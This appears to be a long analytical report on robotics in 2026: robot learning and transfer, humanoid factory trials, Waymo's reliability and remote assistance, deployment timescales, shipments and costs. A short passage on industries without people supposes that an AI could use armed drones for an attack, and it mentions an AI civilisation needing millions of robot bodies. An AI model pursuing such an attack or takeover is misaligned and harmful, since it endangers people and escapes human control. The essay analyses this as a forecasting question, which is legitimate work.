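Physical Intelligence designed many of its tests of π0.7 to measure transfer. Ai and colleagues put robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data and gave them sequences of three to six instructions. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than earlier models had. In another test, they told a robot to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, the reverse of what it had always done in training. Earlier models tended to sort the items as they had in training, while π0.7 usually followed the new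 instruction.

The company also tried moving a skill to a different robot body. Its laundry data came mostly from small, light arms, and none came from a pair of much larger industrial arms. On those, π0.7 folded shirts with an 80% success rate. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation but had never folded a shirt with the large arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7 also changed its technique, bringing the large arms straight down onto the cloth, which suits their shape better than the angled approach people had used with the small arms.

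A person would probably improve quickly after the first few shirts, so the comparison slightly favors the robot. Transfer between robot bodies also remains unusual. Three months later, Google DeepMind (2026) still described it as "incredibly difficult".

New tasks were harder for π0.7 than new places. Without training on either task, it could press the plunger of a French press or scoop rice into a cooker. But when Ai and colleagues simply asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it failed. Someone had to coach it through every step ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"). The company could then train another network on the coaching, without any new teleoperation, and the robot did the job by itself about as well as it had with a coach.

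Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) calls these results the "first signs" of compositional generalization, the ability to combine old skills to do something new. That seems fair. The robot had seen similar appliances in videos of people and in other groups' data, and Ai and colleagues admit that such varied training data makes it hard to say how new any instruction is. Outsiders may soon be able to judge for themselves, since in October Physical Intelligence began letting other developers run its latest models on their own robots.

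### A car factory in November

In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid called Apollo 2 used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

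This was a proof of concept, and the companies did not disclose how many attempts it involved, how long it lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line. Developers had also prepared the robot for the work. The head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, says in 宋 (2026), *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, that a few weeks of additional training greatly improved the model's performance, which fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. The result shows that developers can now prepare a general-purpose robot for a particular factory job in weeks, but how well it would do at another workbench is unknown.

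The laboratory tests covered more tasks. Google DeepMind tried over 200 and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than its previous model's, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a task that used to succeed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. At that last rate, a person would still have to finish the sweeping about half the time.

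### Language models take the controls

Until the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models mostly helped robots with planning, while specialised models controlled their movements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was also good at controlling movements. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, gave it brushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good.

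A painting posted by an employee is only a demonstration, but independent tests soon followed. XDOF, a robotics company, runs a benchmark of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, each repeated 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. With 480 trials, a gain this large is very unlikely to be luck. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done on this benchmark before. Models had failed all 143 previous attempts at the T-shirt task.

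Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests transfer more directly. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout, and often a different version of the task, such as another melody to play on a toy piano.

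GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scenes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model walked to a goal every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks for playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 scenes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra's success with the abacus and failure with the laundry fit the pattern Moravec described.

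The test is still a better guide to transfer than most videos, because every model was tested in new scenes and Artificial Analysis published the failures. But the robot was simulated, and the new scenes involved the same ten tasks the models had practised.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks. On the five that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots.

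Playground also says that relative capability rose more than ninefold in those three months, which sounds more dramatic than it is. It measures capability by the odds of beating π0, Physical Intelligence's first model. These odds have reached about 104 to 1, so the leading model would win 99% of comparisons. At a ninth of those odds, it would still win about 92%. The share of tasks that robots do fairly dependably is easier to interpret, and most tasks were still unsolved by that measure. Playground adds that the robots remain slow and that the cleverest systems cost the most to run.

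A language model can also supervise a vision-language-action model. Anthropic reported in July that the robot model lost most of its effectiveness when earlier language models supervised it. With the best newer ones, it kept most of its effectiveness but still did worse than on its own. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the robot model could not do alone. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) describes a similar pairing of GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 that succeeded in 48% of trials on part of another benchmark.

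### The data gap

Researchers disagree about what would take robots from success rates of 40% or 60% to success at nearly everything. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots lack data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and nobody has anywhere near that many years of robot data.

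That is 876 million hours. If 1,000 robots each recorded 20 hours a day, they would need 120 years to collect as much, and 10,000 robots would need 12. An hour of reading and an hour of robot work don't contain the same amount of useful information, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why teleoperators alone are unlikely to close the gap. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell now, and letting them gather data while they work, as driverless taxis and parcel-sorting machines already do.

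Optimists reply that robots may need far less. A model that has learned about the world from text and pictures can pick up a difficult new skill from a few hours of demonstrations, and it can also learn from ordinary videos of people. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* suggests that, if the π0.7 results hold up, robotics may be close to the point where abilities grow faster than one would expect from the data. Combining skills would help a great deal, because a robot that has learned 20 actions and can apply each to 50 objects can do 1,000 jobs without 1,000 sets of demonstrations.

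The measurements so far support part of this. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry demonstrations by quality and speed and trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With the quality labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average demonstration got worse. Without the labels, adding poor data could make the model worse. They also found that removing a random fifth of the robot data harmed performance on new tasks much less than removing the most varied fifth, so the variety of the data matters as well as the amount.

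These experiments show that more data helps, which Goldberg doesn't dispute, but not how much would be enough. No one can tell from four points on a curve for T-shirts and shorts whether a robot that can do everything in a kitchen needs ten times as much data as today's robots or 10,000 times as much.

### Touch

Brooks thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticised plans to teach humanoids by showing them videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records nothing of what they feel. He described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match, although her eyes and muscles worked normally. He also argued that speech and image recognition succeeded only after engineers had worked out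 how to capture and prepare sound and pictures, and that nobody has done the same for touch. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands for at least another decade.

Holson had made the same assumption when he designed his Olympic events. He thought that keys and peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots had none and managed with cameras and more demonstrations. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with vision and simple grippers.

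That counts strongly against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, but less against a weaker version, in which robots can sometimes do a task without touch but need it to work quickly and succeed nearly always. The Olympic robots succeeded about half the time and were slow, as a person with numb fingers would be. Their teachers also worked without touch, because an operator cannot feel anything through a robot that has no force sensors. Such demonstrations can teach a robot whatever a skilled person can do by sight, but they leave out whatever the person would normally do by feel. Vulcan, the warehouse arm that does work reliably, has force sensors, and Amazon introduced it as its first robot with a sense of touch.

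Cotra suspected that humanoids were held back by their AI, while Lee suspected their hands. XDOF's results favour Cotra's view, at least for simple work, since success on the same 16 tasks doubled in two months when only the language model had changed. Every model failed the laundry task in Artificial Analysis' simulation, but this is weak evidence for Lee's view because Physical Intelligence's robots fold shirts with plain two-fingered grippers. The language models may mainly have lacked practice.

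Results from more elaborate hands give Lee some support. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Google DeepMind's July model, using a many-fingered hand, unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and managed a ziplock bag 40% of the time. Simple grippers did better overall, though on easier tasks. Screwing a bulb in is harder because the robot has to find the start of the thread, which people do largely by feel, whereas almost any twist will take one out. If Brooks is right, robots with sensitive fingers should soon do better at jobs like this one than those that rely on cameras, which should stop improving at them however many demonstrations they are trained on.

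## From a good demonstration to dependable work without supervision

More sensitive fingers might one day let a robot screw in a light bulb 99 times out of 100. The robot would look like a finished product on video, but somebody would still have to stay near it. Most jobs have many steps, and a mistake in any one can spoil the rest.

### Errors over many steps

If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps don't affect one another, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

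| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Clearing a table and loading the dishwasher might take 100 steps, counting every grasp and placement. A robot with a 99% chance of getting each step right would finish without a mistake only about one time in three. If it made errors one-tenth as often, it could do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success.

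Short jobs have the same problem when a robot repeats them all day. The napkin-folding robot with a 99.4% success rate still failed about five times in 24 hours.

People fumble plates too, but they usually notice and try again. If a robot notices and corrects nine in ten of its errors, its failure rate per step effectively falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of finishing the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%. Correcting 99 errors in 100 instead of 90 would help as much as making errors ten times rarer.

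A robot can recover only from mistakes that it can detect and undo. It can pick up a sock it dropped, but it can't restore a glass it broke. It may never detect that it put a greasy plate back in the cupboard with the clean ones.

### When errors come together

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. A robot might work perfectly in 99 kitchens and fail at every step in the hundredth, where shiny steel surfaces confuse its cameras. Its average success per step is 99%, yet it finishes the 100-step job in 99% of kitchens, not the 37% the formula predicts. In other cases, one error can make the next more likely. A plate that leans the wrong way in the rack gets in the way of the next plate, and the result is worse than the formula predicts.

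Correlated failures also make it harder for a robot to recover from its errors. A robot that knocked over a glass because it couldn't see transparent objects will probably not see the broken pieces either. It may correct nine in ten of its errors overall but almost none of this kind.

Robots in a fleet can also fail together, because thousands of them may run the same software and anything that confuses one can confuse them all. Two human drivers rarely make the same mistake in the same minute.

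### The long tail

The *long tail* is engineers' term for the many rare situations that together cause most failures of a nearly finished system. A made-up example shows why fixing them takes so long. A robot can fail in a million different ways. The second most common failure happens half as often as the most common, the third happens a third as often, and so on. The robot starts with a success rate of 98%, and its developers fix the most common problems first.

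| Success rate | Problems fixed so far |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0 |
| 99% | About 750 |
| 99.8% | About 237,000 |
| 99.99% | About 930,000 |

Anyone who extended the trend from the first 750 fixes would be far too optimistic. The later problems are also harder to find, because the rarest happens one-millionth as often as the most common.

But a better vision model may fix thousands of problems at once, including some that nobody has met yet. Motional, an American driverless-car company, described a large gain of this kind in a letter published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. In 2022, about 90% of the cases in which its cars got help from a remote worker involved unusual stationary obstacles. After the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding things, the share fell to about 6%. These are shares of all requests, so they don't show how far the total fell. Getting from 99% to 99.99%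 could therefore take more or less time than past progress suggests. That progress came mostly from fixing common problems, and nobody has a list of the rare ones or knows how many of them the next model will solve.

It also takes a long time to confirm that a robot is 99.99% reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in N attempts, a tester needs about 3N attempts without a failure. For a two-minute task, confirming 99% reliability takes about 300 attempts, or ten hours, and confirming 99.99% takes about 30,000 attempts, or 1,000 hours. Strictly speaking, testing has to start again with each new version of the software.

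### From a motorway near Munich to the first taxis

Driverless cars have the longest record of going from good demonstrations to daily work. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk at which the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. The public began to think of such cars as practical only twenty years later, after the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for robot cars that the American military's research agency held on mock city streets. In 2012 Brooks rode in one of Google's cars onto a Californian freeway and safely back to the office.

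One good ride in a self-driving car is weak evidence that the car is reliable. A car that needed rescuing every 1,000 miles would still complete 98% of 20-mile trips, and a passenger on one of those trips could not tell it from a car that needed rescuing every million miles.

Around 2017, car and technology executives promised that self-driving cars were only a few years away. Brooks collected 20 of their dated predictions. By January 2026, 18 had come due, some of them seven years earlier, and by his count none had come true. He judges them by what "self-driving" meant at the time, a car that went wherever its owner told it with no further human input, even from a distance. Under the same strict definition, one of his own forecasts has not been proved wrong. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before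 2032. He concedes that San Francisco got something that "looks and feels like this" eight years early, but doesn't count it because people help the cars remotely.

Cruise, which General Motors owned, was the first company to run a regular service in San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian after a human driver had hit her, and Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. Despite years of successful rides, this one rare event and Cruise's poor handling of it led General Motors to suspend the service late that year and close it in December 2024.

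### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has become by far the largest American operator. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by the spring of 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). The company had hoped to reach a million a week by the end of that year (Waymo, *2025 year in review*, 2025). In November it was operating in 15 American cities with 4,488 vehicles (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

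Waymo found that over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. It estimates the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies about one every 1.5 million miles for its cars and one every 260,000 for human drivers.

This is Waymo's own analysis, and the result depends on how well it matched the human figures to the streets its cars use. But the gap is so wide that a moderate error in the comparison would not close it. The record is still too short to compare deaths alone. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so average human drivers would have had only three or four in this distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the 3N rule would show only that they cause fewer than one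 death per 90 million miles, about the human average.

The cars also still make mistakes that few human drivers would. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 of them because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped its freeway service in other states too. The company replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Within days it recalled its whole fleet over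 closed freeway lanes and cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

So a car can be several times safer than a human driver on average and still be unfit for a particular kind of road. The error also came back five months after a recall meant to fix it. Construction crews lay out cones and signs differently every night, so "a closed lane" covers many different situations, and a fix that works for most of them can miss the rest.

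### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as an all-way stop, as the law requires. But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, some signals were dark from noon, and its cars crossed them for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and the remote workers fell behind. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service at 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops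 of two minutes or longer. The cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to fetch them after the others. Waymo says that heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops.

The cars did well at individual intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Nobody outside the company would have noticed the requests if they had been spread over a year, but they came together. A hypothetical team that can answer 20 requests a minute copes with 15, but at 25 it falls behind by five every minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting. The waiting cars then hold up others, which is why an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, raises doubts about remote assistance that treats each car as independent. Some of the robotaxis were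 blocking one another, and the workers might have had to free them in the right order.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in such requests, and a way to tell every car in an area that the power is out, so that the cars ask less often. Telling the cars should help in the next power cut, but it also removes some of the checks the company had added as a precaution, and it won't help with other events that might confuse a whole fleet at once. Brooks wonders about an earthquake, which could knock out the phone network and leave the human helpers dealing with their own safety.

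### Does a car with a helper count as driverless?

Waymo's remote workers advise its cars but don't steer them. In its letter to Senator Markey, the company explains that a car sends a question, a worker replies within seconds, and the car may reject the advice. The car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

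Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats the low ratio of agents to cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, and notes that Chinese regulators long required one remote operator for every three cars. Seventy people can't drive the whole fleet remotely, but they could still give the cars frequent advice. Waymo's cars were covering about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour, so each agent on duty was responsible for about 340 miles of driving an hour. If a reply takes 20 seconds, an agent could give 180 an hour, or one for every two miles. That would be enough even if the cars called for help every few miles, which Brooks mentions as a common belief.

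Only the companies know how often people remotely help their self-driving cars. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for this figure, and all seven refused to give it. Waymo argues that the raw number would mislead because so many requests resolve themselves, and says that the rate per mile has fallen sharply. It could show this by publishing the rate of requests that change what a car does. Markey's office also doubts that cars reliably reject bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information.

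In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks counts three groups of people who support each Waymo: customer agents, remote workers who advise the car, and gig workers who are paid around $20 for small jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks saw one of the cars struggle when a delivery truck stopped outside his house with a long load sticking out behind. The Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks stood in its way each time. A human driver would have seen that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have turned round. The car eventually turned round, and Brooks infers that a remote worker had told it to.

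Whether these cars are "driverless" depends on why someone is asking. For a passenger or a pedestrian, the car is autonomous if it handles the next two seconds itself, which it does for nearly all of a trip. Human taxi drivers also phone their dispatchers without being considered remote-controlled, but they carry on when a dispatcher doesn't answer, whereas on 20 December some cars sat in the road. If the question is whether machines could keep working without people, the cars still depend on their helpers and on the workers who clean them and plug them in.

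Better AI could take over some of these jobs sooner than others. A model that understands pictures could probably confirm that a traffic light is dead, but closing a car door requires a robotic arm.

### How far the case carries over

Driverless cars took 38 years to get from Dickmanns's car to a service that crossed 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, but robots that handle objects need not take as long. A driving error at motorway speed can kill someone before anybody reacts, while a robot folding laundry can stop when something goes wrong, usually with only minor damage to the clothes. Developers can therefore release it with a much higher error rate. They also start with large pretrained networks, which developers of driverless cars lacked for most of those 38 years.

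The best evidence for this view comes from cleaning robots. A company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million of them into homes. They miss corners and get stuck under sofas, but these failures hardly matter because the floor can be cleaned the next day and the owner can pull out a stuck robot.

A robot can't safely stop in the middle of some household jobs, such as heating oil on the stove or helping someone out of the bath. A two-legged humanoid also needs power to keep its balance. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but a humanoid with such a button might fall on whoever pressed it. Brooks's former company solved a similar problem for robot arms with a circuit that made the unpowered motors act as brakes. Brooks thinks someone would have to invent an equivalent for walking robots. Lighter robots would do less harm when they fell, but they would be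 too weak to hold up an elderly person.

Handling objects is also harder than driving in some ways. A car has three main controls and has to avoid touching things, whereas a humanoid may have 80 joints and has to touch things all day. Kitchens lack the painted lines and shared rules that make roads more predictable. So even if a household robot needs a lower success rate than a car, that rate may be harder to reach.

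Remote workers could handle the errors a robot fails to correct. Suppose a household robot performs 2,000 steps a day and each of these errors takes a worker five minutes to resolve.

| Success per step, after the robot's own corrections | Calls for help | Help needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 a day | 100 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 a day | 10 minutes |
| 99.99% | One every 5 days | 1 minute |

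At 99%, the owner would be paying for something close to a part-time servant working by video. At 99.9%, one worker could in theory cover 48 homes in an eight-hour shift, though calls would cluster around dinner time, as they did in the power cut. Companies could therefore sell many household robots well before the machines can work alone. Brooks wrote in January that humanoid robot companies' plans for customers' homes all involved a remote operator.

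Factories can reduce the number of rare situations a robot has to handle by designing the workplace around it, as Amazon does in its warehouses. Brooks's current company, Robust AI, has mobile robots in warehouses and factories across North America with no remote operators, although anyone nearby can take hold of one and redirect it. But machines in a factory depend on each other. If 100 robots work in a row and each stops once in 1,000 hours, the line stops about every ten hours. These stops do little harm if a technician can restart the line in ten minutes, but a great deal if the nearest technician is half a day away.

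An industry without people would have no human technicians to repair its robots. If each robot meets a problem about once a year that neither it nor any other machine can fix, only 37% of the robots will still be running after one year and fewer than 1% after five. Imperfect robots could still keep the industry going if other machines built replacements as fast as the robots failed. An attack requires much less reliability. If ten armed drones each have an independent 50% chance of reaching a target, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will reach it. An AI could therefore have robots good enough for an attack long before it had robots good enough to keep a power station running.

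## From a prototype to millions of machines

A few hundred dependable robots might keep a power station running, but the mines, chip factories and railways that supply it would need far more. Cotra told Lee that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies. By most counts, manufacturers have so far built fewer than 100,000 humanoids. Ordinary economic effects also depend on the number of robots, since even a perfect robot would replace very few workers if only a dozen existed.

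### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks that people make bad predictions about technology because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds.

A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. The first mathematical models of neurons date from 1943, but neural networks did not become the dominant method for image recognition until 2012. Once an idea works in the laboratory, improvements may arrive every six months or so, and people can mistake that pace for the speed of the whole process.

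Hype moves much faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but within about a year nearly all the AI advertisements there were for agents. Hype can also vanish quickly. Every company that set out to build the Hyperloop, a proposed system for sending passengers through tubes at great speed, has closed.

Software typically takes 20 years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass use, even though an extra copy costs nothing. Businesses have to change how they work, and many wait to see how it works for others. Linux, a free operating system, appeared in 1991, and within five years every computer science graduate student had heard of it, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes even longer because companies also have to set up factories, supply chains and customer support.

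Reshaping an economy takes longest. Brooks says household electricity, air travel and shipping containers each needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do it. If robots follow the same pattern, a humanoid that first worked well in 2026 would not be common until the late 2040s and would not transform the economy before about 2076.

Brooks gives an example from his own career in *Deployment at scale takes decades*. In 1985 he published a way for a robot to draw a map as it moves and to correct the map when it recognises somewhere it has already been. Hundreds of people worked on the idea, and it still took about 30 years to become practical. It now depends on cheap graphics chips, which were developed for other purposes.

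### Rockets and horses

Brooks chose these examples himself, and some technologies have spread faster. The Falcon 9 rocket, for example, had flown 46 times by the start of 2018, according to the excerpts in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks on the state of AI and Robotics* (2026). Brooks counted 582 launches by January 2026, which he says is growth of 38% a year for eight years. He calls that rate very high for a complex technology and admits he did not foresee it.

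SpaceX lands its boosters and flies them again, so it could multiply its launches without expanding its factories to match. A robot owner can similarly get more work from each machine by running it for two shifts instead of one, but the number of hours in a day limits this gain.

Cars are a better comparison. Seba, Dorr and Libby point out in *This time, we are the horses* that horses provided 95% of private vehicle-miles on American roads in 1907 and less than 20% in 1922. They expect humanoids to displace human labour in the same way. But cars had already been on sale for about 20 years by 1907, so the whole change took about 35 years. That is faster than Brooks's 50 years, but most of that time passed before cars were cheap and reliable enough for ordinary buyers. Humanoids may still be at that earlier stage.

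When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that everyone in his examples had also believed "this time is different". His reply is a fair warning against wishful thinking but not evidence that the cycles have stayed the same length.

### What factories were shipping in late 2026

Estimates of how many humanoids companies ship differ. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000, while Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted about 19,100, according to GDN Online. For the third quarter, Counterpoint counted over 16,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global counted 16,500, according to Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026).

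| Period | Counterpoint | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | 19,100 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 16,000 | 16,500 |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | Over 50,000 | About 60,000 |

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. The counts may differ partly because each group defines a humanoid differently, since some of these machines have two arms but roll on wheels. All the counts show a steep rise.

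Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half. AGIBOT shipped 9,700 and Unitree over 7,000. The American companies Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). AGIBOT's share fell from 43% to 28.8% in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The smaller share still amounted to about 4,600 robots, close to AGIBOT's quarterly average earlier in the year, so the market's growth came from other companies.

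Few of these robots do the jobs that people worry about losing. By Counterpoint Research's count, over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went into entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% went into service and guidance, including shop work. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. *Robots are questions as well as answers* (Mulgan, 2026) puts the number of robots already working in industry at over four million. The research firm IDC (2026) similarly found that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues.

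Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that the world would have installed over 100,000 humanoids by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of that year's installations. So far, the number of humanoids has grown faster than their usefulness. The total is on course to meet the forecast, since 16,000 installations in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 leave only 34,000 to go, but the share going to factories and warehouses would have to quadruple in about a year.

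If Cotra is right that humanoids mainly lack better AI, robots bought for shows could become more useful once their owners install new software. But many of the best-selling models are small, and new software will not help a small robot lift a gearbox. Having more robots also helps with the shortage of training data. If 50,000 robots each recorded 20 hours a day, they would close Goldberg's data gap in under two and a half years, though much of the data would be of the same few dances.

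### What a robot costs per hour

Agility Robotics, an American company that listed its shares in November, has disclosed that customers have agreed to spend $300 million on 1,000 of its Digit robots over three years, or $100,000 a year for each, according to *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026). The materials for the previous model cost $125,000. If the new model's materials cost the same, the $300,000 that each robot brings in over three years leaves $175,000 for assembly, repairs, support and research, which may or may not be enough. Black, a Bloomberg columnist, sees a mismatch between the materials cost and the yearly rent, but Agility pays for the materials once and collects the rent for three years.

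Whether the robot is worth renting depends on how long it runs and how fast it works. At 20 hours a day for 350 days a year, it works 7,000 hours and costs about $14 an hour. If it takes three times as long as a person, it costs about $43 to do what a person does in an hour. At that speed, if it works only eight hours a day for 250 days a year, the same work costs $150.

A robot that has to charge for an hour after every two hours of work can work at most 16 hours a day. Agility's newest model charges faster and runs longer than the last one. When it meets a safety problem it can't interpret, it puts down its load and squats, which partly addresses Brooks's worry about humanoids falling on people.

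Home robots can be much cheaper. Richard van Hooijdonk, a speaker on technology trends, lists 1X's NEO at $20,000 but says domestic robots are far from ready for unsupervised daily use.

### From 50,000 robots a year to 100 million

Counterpoint forecasts 50,000 humanoids for 2026, about three times its figure for 2025. Suppose the world eventually makes 100 million a year, slightly more than its current output of cars and trucks. Production would have to grow 2,000-fold, or about 11 doublings. If it grows by a fraction g each year, this takes ln 2,000 / ln(1 + g) years.

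| Yearly growth from 2026 | One million a year | 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 2029 | 2033 (7 years) |
| Doubles | 2030 | 2037 (11 years) |
| 79% | 2031 | 2039 (13 years) |
| 38%, as for Falcon 9 | 2035 | 2050 (24 years) |

The 79% row shows the growth needed to reach IDC's forecast of 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Smart Analytics Global expects about half a million that year, and the research firm Omdia thinks shipments could pass one million by the early 2030s. All three therefore expect growth to slow. That is reasonable, because tripling from 16,000 to about 50,000 robots takes a few new assembly lines, whereas tripling from 30 million would mean adding 60 million robots in a year.

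Growth has been faster than at least one forecast, though. In June, Fortune reported that the bank Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 humanoids in 2026. By the end of September, manufacturers had already delivered over 38,000 worldwide, nearly all of them Chinese. Part of the difference arises because Morgan Stanley excludes prototypes and robots that companies build for their own use (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). Even so, 2026 should have surprised anyone who expected humanoids to arrive slowly.

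### Learning curves

Growth on this scale requires prices to fall. A *learning curve* is the pattern in which the cost of making something falls by about the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the cost falls by a fraction b with each doubling, then after n doublings it is the starting cost multiplied by (1 − b)ⁿ. While production grows at a steady rate, the total doubles as often as the yearly output does, so the 11 doublings above can serve for both. Starting from the $125,000 that Agility paid for materials:

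| Fall in cost per doubling | After 5 doublings | After 11 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $74,000 | $39,000 |
| 20% | $41,000 | $11,000 |
| 30% | $21,000 | $2,500 |

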